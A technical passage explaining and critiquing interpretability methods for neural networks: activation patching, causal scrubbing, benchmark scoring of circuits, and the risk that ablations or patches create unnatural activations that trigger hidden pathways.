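A researcher can insert corrupted values into a clean run or clean values into a corrupted run. In the prompts above, the repeated name is "John" in the clean run and "Mary" in the corrupted run.

Inserting a head's corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary for the right answer. If "Mary" loses its lead, the clean value was necessary under those conditions. Inserting the clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Mary" as the answer. Each test can miss components that the other finds, depending on whether components back each other up or depend on each other.

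Restoring components and corrupting them also pick out sets of different sizes. A restored component's output already reflects the work of earlier components, which is why restoring the S-Inhibition Heads alone was enough to recover the answer in Zhang and Nanda's experiment with swapped names. But for the model to still answer "Mary" when everything outside a chosen set is corrupted, the set must include the whole chain from the names to the output. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring two paths brings the answer back, but keeping the answer while corrupting everything else requires leaving three paths clean.

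To find candidate components, they recommend patching one component at a time, using prompts that differ only slightly. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend corrupting everything outside it at once, using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### The pair decides what can be found

The main advantage of a paired prompt is that the researcher can choose which information to change. For "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that represent its language. Zero or mean ablation can disrupt both kinds of information at once. The table applies this to the IOI prompt, whose names are Mary, John and John, using the options that Heimersheim and Nanda list.

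| Names in the partner prompt | Right answer | What differs between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | Which names appear |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and where it appeared |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not where it appeared |
| Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | Which names appear, and whether any is repeated |

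Patching cannot detect a component that responds in the same way to both prompts, because it replaces the component's value with an identical one. Every prompt in the table calls for a name, so none of these pairs will reveal a component that only signals that a name comes next. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that only recognise a political leader or signal that the answer is a country. The model may need all of these components. A circuit found with one pair therefore explains only why the model responds differently to those two prompts, which can be much less than the whole behaviour.

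Many tasks don't have a natural pair of inputs. Changing one name in a template is easy, but it is much harder to decide what to change in a paragraph from a novel when nobody knows which of its features the next word depends on. This probably helps explain why so much of the literature studies templated sentences.

A paired value also retains some information about the input. The partner of a prompt about Mary and John is also about Mary and John, so patched components can still carry information about which two names the prompt contains. This is why counterfactual patching is only a partial ablation in Li and Janson's terms. When each prompt has a fixed partner with the opposite answer, the patched value even identifies the right answer, since head 9.9 promotes "John" exactly when the answer is "Mary".

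Random resampling breaks the connection with the input, but the replacement value usually still carries information. When head 9.9 promotes "Alice", later components receive specific but false information, a problem called spoofing. Researchers who want a realistic value therefore have to accept either some information about the current prompt or misleading information about a different one.

### Causal scrubbing

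The methods so far test components or sets of components. An explanation usually includes the further claim that a component represents something in particular. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a way to test such claims in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

Suppose that, according to an explanation of IOI, the only relevant information head 9.9 represents is the recipient's name. Then the head's output on "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" should work as well as its output on the original prompt, because the answer to both is "Mary". Swapping the head's activation between any two prompts with the same answer should not hurt the model's performance. If another head is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its activation with its value on any other prompt should not hurt performance either. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps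 that an explanation permits and measures how much worse the model performs.

Formally, a hypothesis consists of the model written as a graph of computations, a simpler graph meant to explain it, and a map from the simpler graph's nodes to the model's nodes. For each reference input, the algorithm works backwards from the output. At a node with a claimed meaning, it picks a random input on which the simpler graph gives that node the same value. It then does the same for each component that feeds into the node, so the chosen inputs can differ between branches. If the hypothesis treats one of these components as unimportant, the algorithm instead uses a random example from the whole dataset. It compares the final output with the correct label of the reference input.

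The score is the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L_model is the ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. A perfect explanation recovers 100%, and an explanation in which the outputs are unrelated to the inputs recovers 0%.

Redwood Research illustrates the swaps with a model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, component C reads the third, and the model outputs "true" if either of the first two numbers is above 3. A should give equivalent activations on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. If the hypothesis is right, swapping these activations doesn't hurt the model's performance, and neither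 does giving C any number.

To see how the score works, suppose the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the loss is the share of wrong answers. The model makes no errors, and the correct hypothesis recovers 100%. If a hypothesis omits B, the algorithm keeps A's output but gives B a random input.

- When the first digit is above 3, which happens 60% of the time, the answer is still right.
- In the other 40% of cases the answer depends on the second digit. The random digit and the real one fall on different sides of the threshold 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the scrubbed loss is 0.4 × 0.48, or 19.2%.
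- The right answer is "true" for 84% of inputs, so shuffling the outputs gives a loss of 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 26.9%.

The same explanation can score very differently on different scales. The incomplete hypothesis describes half of the mechanism and gives the right answer on about 81% of inputs, but it recovers (26.9 − 19.2)/26.9, or about 29%.

### Why resample instead of using zero or the mean

Redwood Research argues for resampling because it directly tests what people usually mean when they say that a component doesn't matter. They mean that its output contains nothing about this particular input that the task requires, although the model may still need the output to look normal. This is a weaker claim than saying that nothing uses the output, which would imply that replacing it with enormous numbers has no effect. Almost any real component would fail that test. A randomly drawn activation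 keeps the usual range and variation and breaks only the link with the input. Zero and mean ablation instead test whether a slightly different model, with a fixed value in that place, still works.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives two examples of how a fixed value can mislead. In one, a model that predicts numbers happens to give larger answers whenever a module's output is exactly at its mean, a value that never occurred in training. Mean ablation therefore makes this irrelevant module look useful on data where the model's predictions tend to be too high, and improves the predictions on data where they tend to be too low.

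The other example is a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned from dropout training to switch to M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation triggers the switch, so performance barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. A randomly drawn output doesn't resemble zero, so the model doesn't switch to M3 and performance drops. This is a good argument for using resampling to detect that the model uses M2, but a weaker one for treating the size of the drop as M2's importance, because the resampled output also feeds false information to the rest of the model.

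### What the scores showed, and how they can mislead

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Earlier work had suggested that two heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. An explanation with added detail about how the first two heads work recovered 88% of the loss. One with added detail about the third head instead recovered 84%, and one with both recovered 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so any error in it has more chances to reduce the loss recovered.

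The other test examined induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". The standard account of these heads recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. Chan and colleagues then revised the account to let the heads match groups of three tokens instead of single ones, let more information through from the first layer, and treat three first-layer heads separately. The revised account recovered 86%. This is probably the best evidence that the method is useful, because it exposed a gap in a widely accepted explanation and helped to fill most of it.

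The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The parentheses model is very confident, so shuffling its outputs produces a loss of 4.30, and the explanation that recovered 72% had a loss of 1.22. About three quarters of the strings were unbalanced, so a rule that ignored the string and always reported those odds would have had a loss of about 0.6. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends the shuffled baseline on the grounds that the aim is to explain why the model makes its guesses, including the confident ones. That is reasonable, but it means that an explanation can score 72% and still have a higher loss than a rule that ignores the string.

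A wrong hypothesis can also recover the full loss. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with a program that should add up a list of numbers but always adds 2 too many. The last number is always +1 or −1. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, causal scrubbing replaces it at random. In half of the cases the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter it changes from +1 to −1 and the error falls to 0, and in the remaining quarter it changes from −1 to +1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, against 6 for random labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Checking the errors one example at a time would have revealed the changes. Errors can cancel in this way only if the model makes mistakes to begin with, because a model with no errors cannot improve.

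The test also can't distinguish between features that always occur together. In the IOI prompts, the repeated name is always the giver's. The hypothesis that a head detects the repeated name would therefore permit the same swaps, and get the same score, as the hypothesis that it detects the giver. Telling them apart would require prompts in which the repeated name isn't the giver's.

Some researchers worry that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of whether a circuit is useful. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* replies that this kind of explanation predicts that the swaps are harmless, so it is hard to see how the explanation could be true if they aren't. This seems right if the explanation is meant to be complete. A rough sketch is expected to fail the test, but it is unclear how rough it can be and still be useful.

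Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, has since become pessimistic about that. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, he describes the method's main contribution as negative results, including mediocre scores for IOI. These results led the group to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He also came to doubt that anyone knew what a given percentage of recovered loss meant, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Another commenter reported better results on toy models, including an explanation of modular arithmetic that held up well.

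### The benchmark convention

Causal scrubbing never became the standard test, partly because it is laborious to implement and explanations tend to score poorly on it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, scores circuits with the simpler counterfactual patching. It pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual and covers four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the benchmark includes only model-task combinations with at least 75% accuracy.

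*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring and a competition based on it. A method ranks the model's edges, and the organisers use the ranking to build nine circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model. They patch everything outside each circuit with its value on the partner prompt. They then rescale the logit difference as Hanna and colleagues do, so that the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit, with everything patched, scores 0. In IOI, the empty circuit's logit difference is about as large as the full model's but favours the wrong name, so a circuit with a logit difference of zero scores about 0.5.

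Two numbers summarize the nine results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of this score against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. CPR measures how well the circuits perform the task. CMD measures how closely they match the model and increases whether they do better or worse than it, so CMD is more relevant for explaining the model.

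Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, an approach listed in the table as the hybrid ensemble. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the training prompts, then chose among the rest with an optimiser. The third team's method, isolating path effects, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. The table compares these methods with Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG on IOI.

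| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable edges with optimiser | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Isolating path effects | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, since the ranking depends on the measure. Many entries covered only some of the models and tasks, and the competition didn't compare how much computing they needed. By CMD, the new methods hardly improve on EAP-IG here because there is little room for improvement, though there is more on harder tasks. On the harder of the two sets of science questions, the best CMD for Llama-3.1 was 0.18. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, the method that selects stable edges scored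 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

The low distances on IOI provide little information about small circuits. CMD is an area over the proportion of edges, so circuits with less than 2% of the edges make up only 2% of the range. A method whose circuits scored 0 below 2% and were perfect above it would still have a CMD of about 0.02. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, which is more than many of the circuits that people try to interpret contain.

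CPR has a different problem. A value of 2.43 means the circuits score far above the full model on average. If the benchmark's prompts behaved like those of Wang and colleagues, it would correspond to a logit difference of nearly 14, compared with 3.56 for the full model. Counterfactual patching probably contributes to this. Some heads in GPT-2 small, such as 10.7, lower the logit of the right name. When a circuit leaves out such a head, patching gives the head its value from the partner prompt, where it lowers the logit of the other name instead. Leaving it out therefore raises the logit difference by more than removing its effect would, and a search for high CPR will favour circuits that omit such heads.

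The competition also leaves open whether its entries find the right edges, because Arad and colleagues list no results for them on MIB's model with a known circuit. On that model, the activation version of EAP-IG scored 0.81 for picking out the right edges, and a random ranking scored 0.44.

A separate track of the competition uses counterfactual patching to test claims about what features represent, much as causal scrubbing does. A team might propose that certain features within an activation represent whether an addition involves carrying a one. The test replaces only those features with their values from another sum and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. For features representing a city's continent in Llama-3.1, the existing method succeeded in 75% of cases on average and the best entry in 84%. For carrying, the existing method scored 54% and the entry 53%. The entries used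 nonlinear functions to identify the features, and Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible functions can find variables that the model doesn't represent.

The benchmark has remained in use since the competition. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported results for RelP, a variant of attribution patching that changes how the gradient passes backwards through the network. On Llama-3.1, RelP had the lowest CMD on three of the five tasks and the second lowest on the other two. The paper compared RelP with the methods in the original benchmark but not with the 2025 entries.

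## Whether the altered activations are ones the model could produce

Constants and random noise usually give a component a value it never produces on a real input. Critics of these methods argue that the output then shows how the network responds to values that did not occur in training, which may have little to do with how it normally works. Training shapes a network's response only to the activations that occur during training, so its response to any others is more or less arbitrary.

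An activation is off-distribution if the model would not produce it on ordinary inputs. A combination of activations can also be off-distribution even when each one is normal on its own, and inserting values the model actually produced does not prevent this.

### What each replacement preserves

The table compares the replacement values with the component's normal activations over many prompts. Matched noise is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each entry of the activation, as in the bottleneck methods.

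| Replacement | Mean | Variance | Correlations within the component | Consistency with other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | No, falls to 0 | No | No |
| Mean | Yes | No, falls to 0 | No | No |
| Optimal constant | Not in general | No, falls to 0 | No | Only as far as training rewards it |
| Whole vector from a random prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whole vector from a paired prompt | Usually | Usually | Yes | For whatever the two prompts share |
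| Matched noise only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Signal mixed with matched noise (fixed λ) | Yes | No, falls | Weakened | Partly |
| Noise added to the signal | Yes | No, rises | Weakened | Partly |

Noise matched to each entry's mean and variance loses the correlations between entries because each entry is drawn independently. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, either both +1 or both −1. Matched noise gives them opposite signs half the time. A later neuron whose input is the difference between the two entries is inactive on every real prompt, but the noise can activate it.

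Schulz and colleagues consider a Gaussian distribution reasonable because activations after linear or convolutional layers tend to have one. Their assumption that the entries are independent is less justified. It inflates the estimate of information, and it is unclear how later layers respond to noise that lacks the usual correlations.

A whole vector from another prompt keeps its internal correlations but may be inconsistent with activations in the rest of the network. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A layer computes h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and the network's decision depends on the sign of the result. On real inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the sign depends only on h₃ and h₄. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and a result of 1, while another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and a result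 of −1. Copying only h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the result becomes −1. An experimenter would probably conclude that h₂ carries the decision. But 3 is a normal value for h₂, and the decision flipped only because h₁ stayed at 1. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, though partial cancellation would cause a milder version of the same error.

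Adding noise to the signal keeps the original values as part of the sum, but the noise can be much larger than they are. With noise of three standard deviations, the usual level in causal tracing, the variance rises to about ten times normal (1 + 3²), and the correlation between any two entries falls to about a tenth of its original value.

### A component that is always 9 or 11

To see when these departures matter, suppose a component outputs 9 or 11 with equal probability, and the next layer subtracts 10 to give −1 or +1. We measure the damage from replacing the component's output as the average squared change in the next layer's output.

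- Zero changes the output to −10, which is 9 away from −1 and 11 away from +1. The damage is (81 + 121)/2 = 101.
- The mean, 10, gives an output of 0, which is always 1 away. The damage is 1.
- Resampling gives the right value half the time and is off by 2 the other half, so the damage is 4/2 = 2.
- Matched noise has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. The noise and the lost signal each contribute 1, for a total of 2.
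- Added noise with a standard deviation of 3 does damage of 9, its own variance.

Of these alterations, only added noise leaves any information about whether the value was 9 or 11. Yet it does nine times as much damage as replacing the value with the mean, which removes that information completely. The size of the damage therefore doesn't measure how much information was lost.

Suppose the next layer also adds 5 whenever it receives a value strictly between 9.5 and 10.5. Real inputs never produce such values, so this addition doesn't affect the undisturbed model's output, and training would not have discouraged it.

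| Replacement | Damage, original layer | Damage, altered layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 101 |
| Mean | 1 | 26 |
| Resample | 2 | 2 |
| Matched noise only | 2 | 11.6 |
| Half signal, half matched noise | 0.5 | 12.4 |
| Added noise, standard deviation 3 | 9 | 12.1 |
| Best constant | 1 | 1.25 |

Replacing the activation with its mean now produces an output of 5, which is 6 away from −1 and 4 away from +1, so the damage is (36 + 16)/2 = 26. Matched noise lands in the gap 38.3% of the time. When it does, the extra 5 adds 25 to the damage on average, so the total is 2 + 0.383 × 25, or about 11.6. Resampling is unaffected because it only inserts 9 or 11.

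The best constant is 9.5 or 10.5, at the edge of the gap. Its output is half a unit from zero, so the damage is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The component never outputs 9.5, but this constant does less damage than resampling, which uses real values that can still give later layers information about the wrong input (spoofing). This example illustrates the argument for optimal ablation, although the constant can avoid the gap only because the optimiser has measured the damage on both sides of it.

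The half-and-half mixture does the least damage in the original layer, since half the signal survives. Surprisingly, it does more damage than pure noise in the altered layer. Mixing pulls the values towards the mean, so they land in the gap 47.7% of the time.

Mixing can shift the mean as well as reduce the variance, as Schulz and colleagues show in an appendix. Their λ and the activation R both depend on the input X, so the mean of the mixture is E[R] + cov(λ, R). If the optimiser leaves 11 unchanged in the same component but replaces 9 with noise, the mean rises from 10 to 10.5 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.75. IBCircuit uses the same gates for every prompt, so its mixtures keep the original mean and only the variance shrinks.

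### The earlier debate about pixels and words

Researchers faced this problem with inputs before components. To find out which pixels a classifier relied on, they covered some of them and measured how its score changed, but a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training set. Classifiers are also sensitive to small changes, so covering a tile can disrupt the output even if the tile contained nothing useful. This is one reason Schulz and colleagues ran their degradation test in both directions. An attribution method can do well when the tiles it ranks most important are removed first merely by finding tiles whose removal disrupts the output, but that doesn't help it when the tiles it ranks least important are removed first.

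Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2018, called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR removes the pixels that a method ranks as most important, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures how much worse it performs. Schulz and colleagues note that this avoids out-of-domain inputs but takes a great deal of computation. The retrained network can also learn to use pixels that the original one ignored, so ROAR measures which pixels contain useful information rather than which ones the original network used.

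Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal argued in 2021 that explanations computed on unfamiliar inputs partly reflect arbitrary factors such as the network's random starting weights. They proposed including inputs with missing features in training, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. This is similar to training with dropout or with Murphy's built-in bottlenecks, and here too the explanations describe a model trained specially for the purpose.

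Dominik Janzing and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view in 2020. They argued that to find out what a function does with a feature, one should draw the feature's replacement independently of the other features, even if some of the resulting combinations never occur. For example, suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, and the two are always equal in the data. If the replacement for the first input has to be consistent with the second, it can only be the original value, so the output doesn't change and the first input looks irrelevant. An independent replacement reveals that the model depends on the first input, but only by creating an input whose two values differ.

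A component's output is determined by the activations before it. If those stay the same and the output changes, the network is in a state that no prompt could have produced. The only fully consistent replacement is the original output, which removes nothing. Every ablation of a single component, including resample ablation, is therefore off-distribution in the strict sense. This is probably the best reply to the demand that interventions stay on distribution. The practical question is whether the later layers react to the change in a way that misleads the experimenter.

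*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to replace the output with something. In that study, the choice of replacement made little difference to small removals. When the researchers replaced only the components that their method had linked to a prediction, zeros, means and resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of one another. The choice mattered much more when they kept those components and replaced everything else. The model then kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with resampled values. Zeros also remove the components that reduce support for the predicted token, whereas resampled values probably add support for other tokens. So resampling can disrupt a circuit when nearly everything around it comes from another input, even though each value is one the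 model actually produces.

### Measuring how far interventions stray

Grant and colleagues prove that patching some of the entries of an activation will eventually produce an activation outside the region of natural activations, unless that region has a very particular shape. Suppose the natural activations have two entries and fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first entry of (r, 0) with the second entry of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

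By the general theorem, patching is guaranteed to stay within the region of possible activations only if every combination of individually possible values is also possible. If the region is also convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Real activations have correlated entries, so they don't fill a box.

The proof concerns patching part of a vector. A head's whole output, copied from another prompt, is one the model can produce, since it did so on that prompt. But the outputs of all the heads in a layer can be joined into one long vector, and replacing one head's output then patches part of that vector. The theorem implies that all such swaps give combinations the model could produce only if each head's possible outputs can occur alongside every possible combination of the others'. It doesn't determine how often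 swaps give other combinations, or how far those are from ones the model could produce, so both have to be measured in experiments.

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with altered ones for three common methods of altering them. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a combination of a few learned features, and this imperfect reconstruction replaces the original. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in an activation encode a variable and swaps only the values along those directions between two inputs. They tested the first two methods on Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and DAS on an earlier model of similar size.

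Grant and colleagues measured the gap between altered and natural activations with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They say this doesn't make the methods or their results wrong. The result is also only indirect evidence about ablation and noise injection, since none of the three methods replaces a component with a constant, a resampled value or Gaussian noise. For Gaussian noise, they rely on Zhang and Nanda's finding that it disturbs attention patterns.

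### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the model's natural activations harmless if the later computation is unaffected by it. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect, however unnatural the new activation is. Similarly, if the later layers use only the sign of some value, changing that value from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs together with the rest of the activation.

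Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. The extra 5 in the 9-or-11 example is a hidden pathway, and it made mean ablation look much more damaging than the loss of information justified. They are more concerned about hidden pathways that produce the answer the experimenter hoped for, because nobody is likely to investigate a successful result.

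Their example is a toy network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' activations is positive. Some class-A inputs activate the first unit, others activate the second, and no natural input activates the third. They take the activations for a class-B input and add the difference between the two classes' average activations. The network switches to class A, as expected, but only the third unit is active. The experiment seems to confirm that the difference vector captures how the network recognises class A, but the network never uses the third unit to recognise natural class-A inputs.

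The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because for the other of their two class-B inputs, the patch switches the answer through the first unit, which is a normal route. The same patch can therefore be pernicious on one input and unobjectionable on another. They also report that the switch disappears if the patched activation is first projected onto the region between class A's activations, and they take this to confirm that the departure caused the switch. But in both cases the projected point is the average of class A's activations, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], and the network gives that average a total of exactly zero, so by the network's own rule it doesn't belong to class A. A point between natural activations is therefore not necessarily one that the model treats as natural, which is also the weakness of mean ablation.

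Bayat Makou and colleagues illustrate this weakness with points on a circle, whose mean lies at the centre and not on the circle. Language models contain structures roughly like this. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and found that the average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop. They then replaced the activation with points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the loop, the model's answer moved smoothly through the days in between, but when it ran straight through the interior, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some of their tasks, points near the middle of the straight line made unrelated words more probable than any sensible answer.

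An ideal ablation of the day of the week would leave the model equally unsure among all seven days. The mean over all the days lies inside the loop the days form, where the model's behaviour seems less orderly than that. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test mean ablation, so how badly it does there is still unknown.

Departing from natural activations can also do damage that the experimenter's prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend their toy network with a signal from the context and a third class, C. After the patch, the network still outputs "A" when the signal is weak, so the intervention looks harmless. But the network now outputs "C" once the signal exceeds 0.75, compared with 1.25 on natural activations. They call this a dormant behavioural change and concede that ruling it out would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

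### Dormant pathways in subspace patching

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda constructed a hidden pathway of this kind in 2023, for methods that patch a single direction within an activation. The pathway combines two directions. One varies with the input, but the later layers don't use it. The other would change the output but is dormant, meaning it never varies on natural inputs.

Suppose an activation is (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on another. The next layer ignores the first entry and would respond to the second, but the second is always 0, so neither entry carries information from the input to the output. An experimenter then patches from the first prompt into the second along the diagonal between the two axes. The two activations differ by √2 along the diagonal, so the patch adds (1, 1) and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). Patching from the second prompt into the first turns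 (1, 0) into (0, −1). Because the second entry is now 1 or −1, the output changes just as it would if the diagonal encoded the variable the experimenter was looking for.

Patching the whole activation avoids this illusion. It would replace (−1, 0) with (1, 0), and the output would correctly stay the same. In a reply to Makelov and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how often such constructions arise in practice. The dispute is hard to settle with an ordinary model, because nobody knows in advance which patches succeed for the wrong reason.

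Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The planted units are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but the units can fire when an intervention pushes later activations outside their normal range. Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing between "he" and "she", and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They counted a successful intervention as using the wrong mechanism if the answer flipped back when they switched the planted units off.

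Using an optimiser to search for an intervention is risky because it can exploit the planted pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS to find the direction that encodes gender in models whose planted pathways worked by pushing individual neurons out of range. The pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. For verbs, where the natural signal is strong, they did so in 0.2% to 76% of successes, and the share was generally larger in the larger models. Trained constants and trained noise gates also come from optimisers, so they could in principle exploit such pathways, though Liu and Chen did not test them.

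The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended on pushing neurons outside their normal range, and among patches of the whole activation, none did in any model or task. The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most important directions. About 30% of its successes on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious.

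However, the check rarely catches wrong-mechanism successes in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unnatural. Liu and Chen also planted pathways of this kind, and the check flagged at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved them, compared with 80% to 94% of those that involved out-of-range neurons. Resampling and patching tend to produce these unnatural combinations of normal values. Liu and Chen's tests also did not include zero ablation, mean ablation or Gaussian noise, so the figure of 0.8% can't be assumed to apply to those methods.

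### Why distance is a poor warning

Liu and Chen found that an altered activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably identify bad interventions. They paired interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with genuine successes, and checked how often the wrong-mechanism one was further from natural activations, where 50% is chance. The share was between 20% and 62% for two common measures, the distance to the nearest natural activations and the distance to a flat surface fitted through them. In most of their tests, the wrong-mechanism successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in activation change the model's decision, whereas a genuine success often requires a bigger one.

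A better test reruns each intervention while holding neurons in later layers within the range seen on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This ranked the success that used the wrong mechanism above the genuine one in 82% to 100% of pairs when individual neurons had left their natural range. When only the combination of activations was unnatural, that share dropped to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. First adjusting each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones raised it to 73% or more in most cases, but not for gender in Qwen2.5-7B.

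*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score responses during training, nevertheless relies on distance. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the average, which accounts for the variance of each entry and the correlations between entries, exceeds 2. For Gaussian activations with d entries, this distance is typically about √d, so an ordinary activation with 768 entries would be about 28 from the average. With the formula and threshold as stated, the library would flag almost everything. It then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score, but one would also expect a large effect from patching a component that matters.

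Comparing two positions is more informative than applying a threshold. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigates where Gemma 3 prepares the confidence it states. The altered activations had nearly the same direction and length as the originals. Interventions at the next position, used as a control, moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation for the effect. A hidden pathway at the position of interest remains possible, because the later layers may not use the activations at the control position.

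The distance between the original and patched activations also matters for a reason unrelated to whether the patched value is natural. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the measured effect of a patch includes interactions, meaning the extent to which the component's effect depends on the state of other components. These interactions grow with that distance and are negligible if the model is nearly affine (linear plus a constant) between the two activations. Two natural activations can be far apart, so the effect of a patch between very different prompts may reflect the other components as much as the one under test. This supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to search with prompts that differ only slightly.

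### Keeping interventions on distribution

Grant and colleagues reduce the differences between altered and natural activations by penalising them during training. If an activation should encode the value u for one variable and w for another after a swap, they average the natural activations from inputs that have both values. They then add a term to the loss that pulls the altered activation towards this average in both position and direction. For DAS on the Llama-based model, a small weight on this term reduced the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

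An experiment on a synthetic task with ten classes replaced the usual loss with a version of the term alone. The distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned swaps also transferred better to classes held out of training. Over 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in how well the swaps transferred, and accuracy was lower when the distance was larger.

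This remedy works only for interventions that involve training, and it needs labels for the variables, so it can't make zero ablation or plain resampling more natural. Its target is an average, which may itself be unnatural. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures from natural activations reduce the risk of activating a hidden pathway but don't eliminate it. Liu and Chen got a more direct result by penalising unnatural activations in the later layers. Without the penalty, at least 98.5% of DAS's gender successes in GPT-2 small depended mainly on planted, out-of-range pathways. The penalty cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS had no access to the genuine signal, nearly all its remaining successes still came from the planted pathways.

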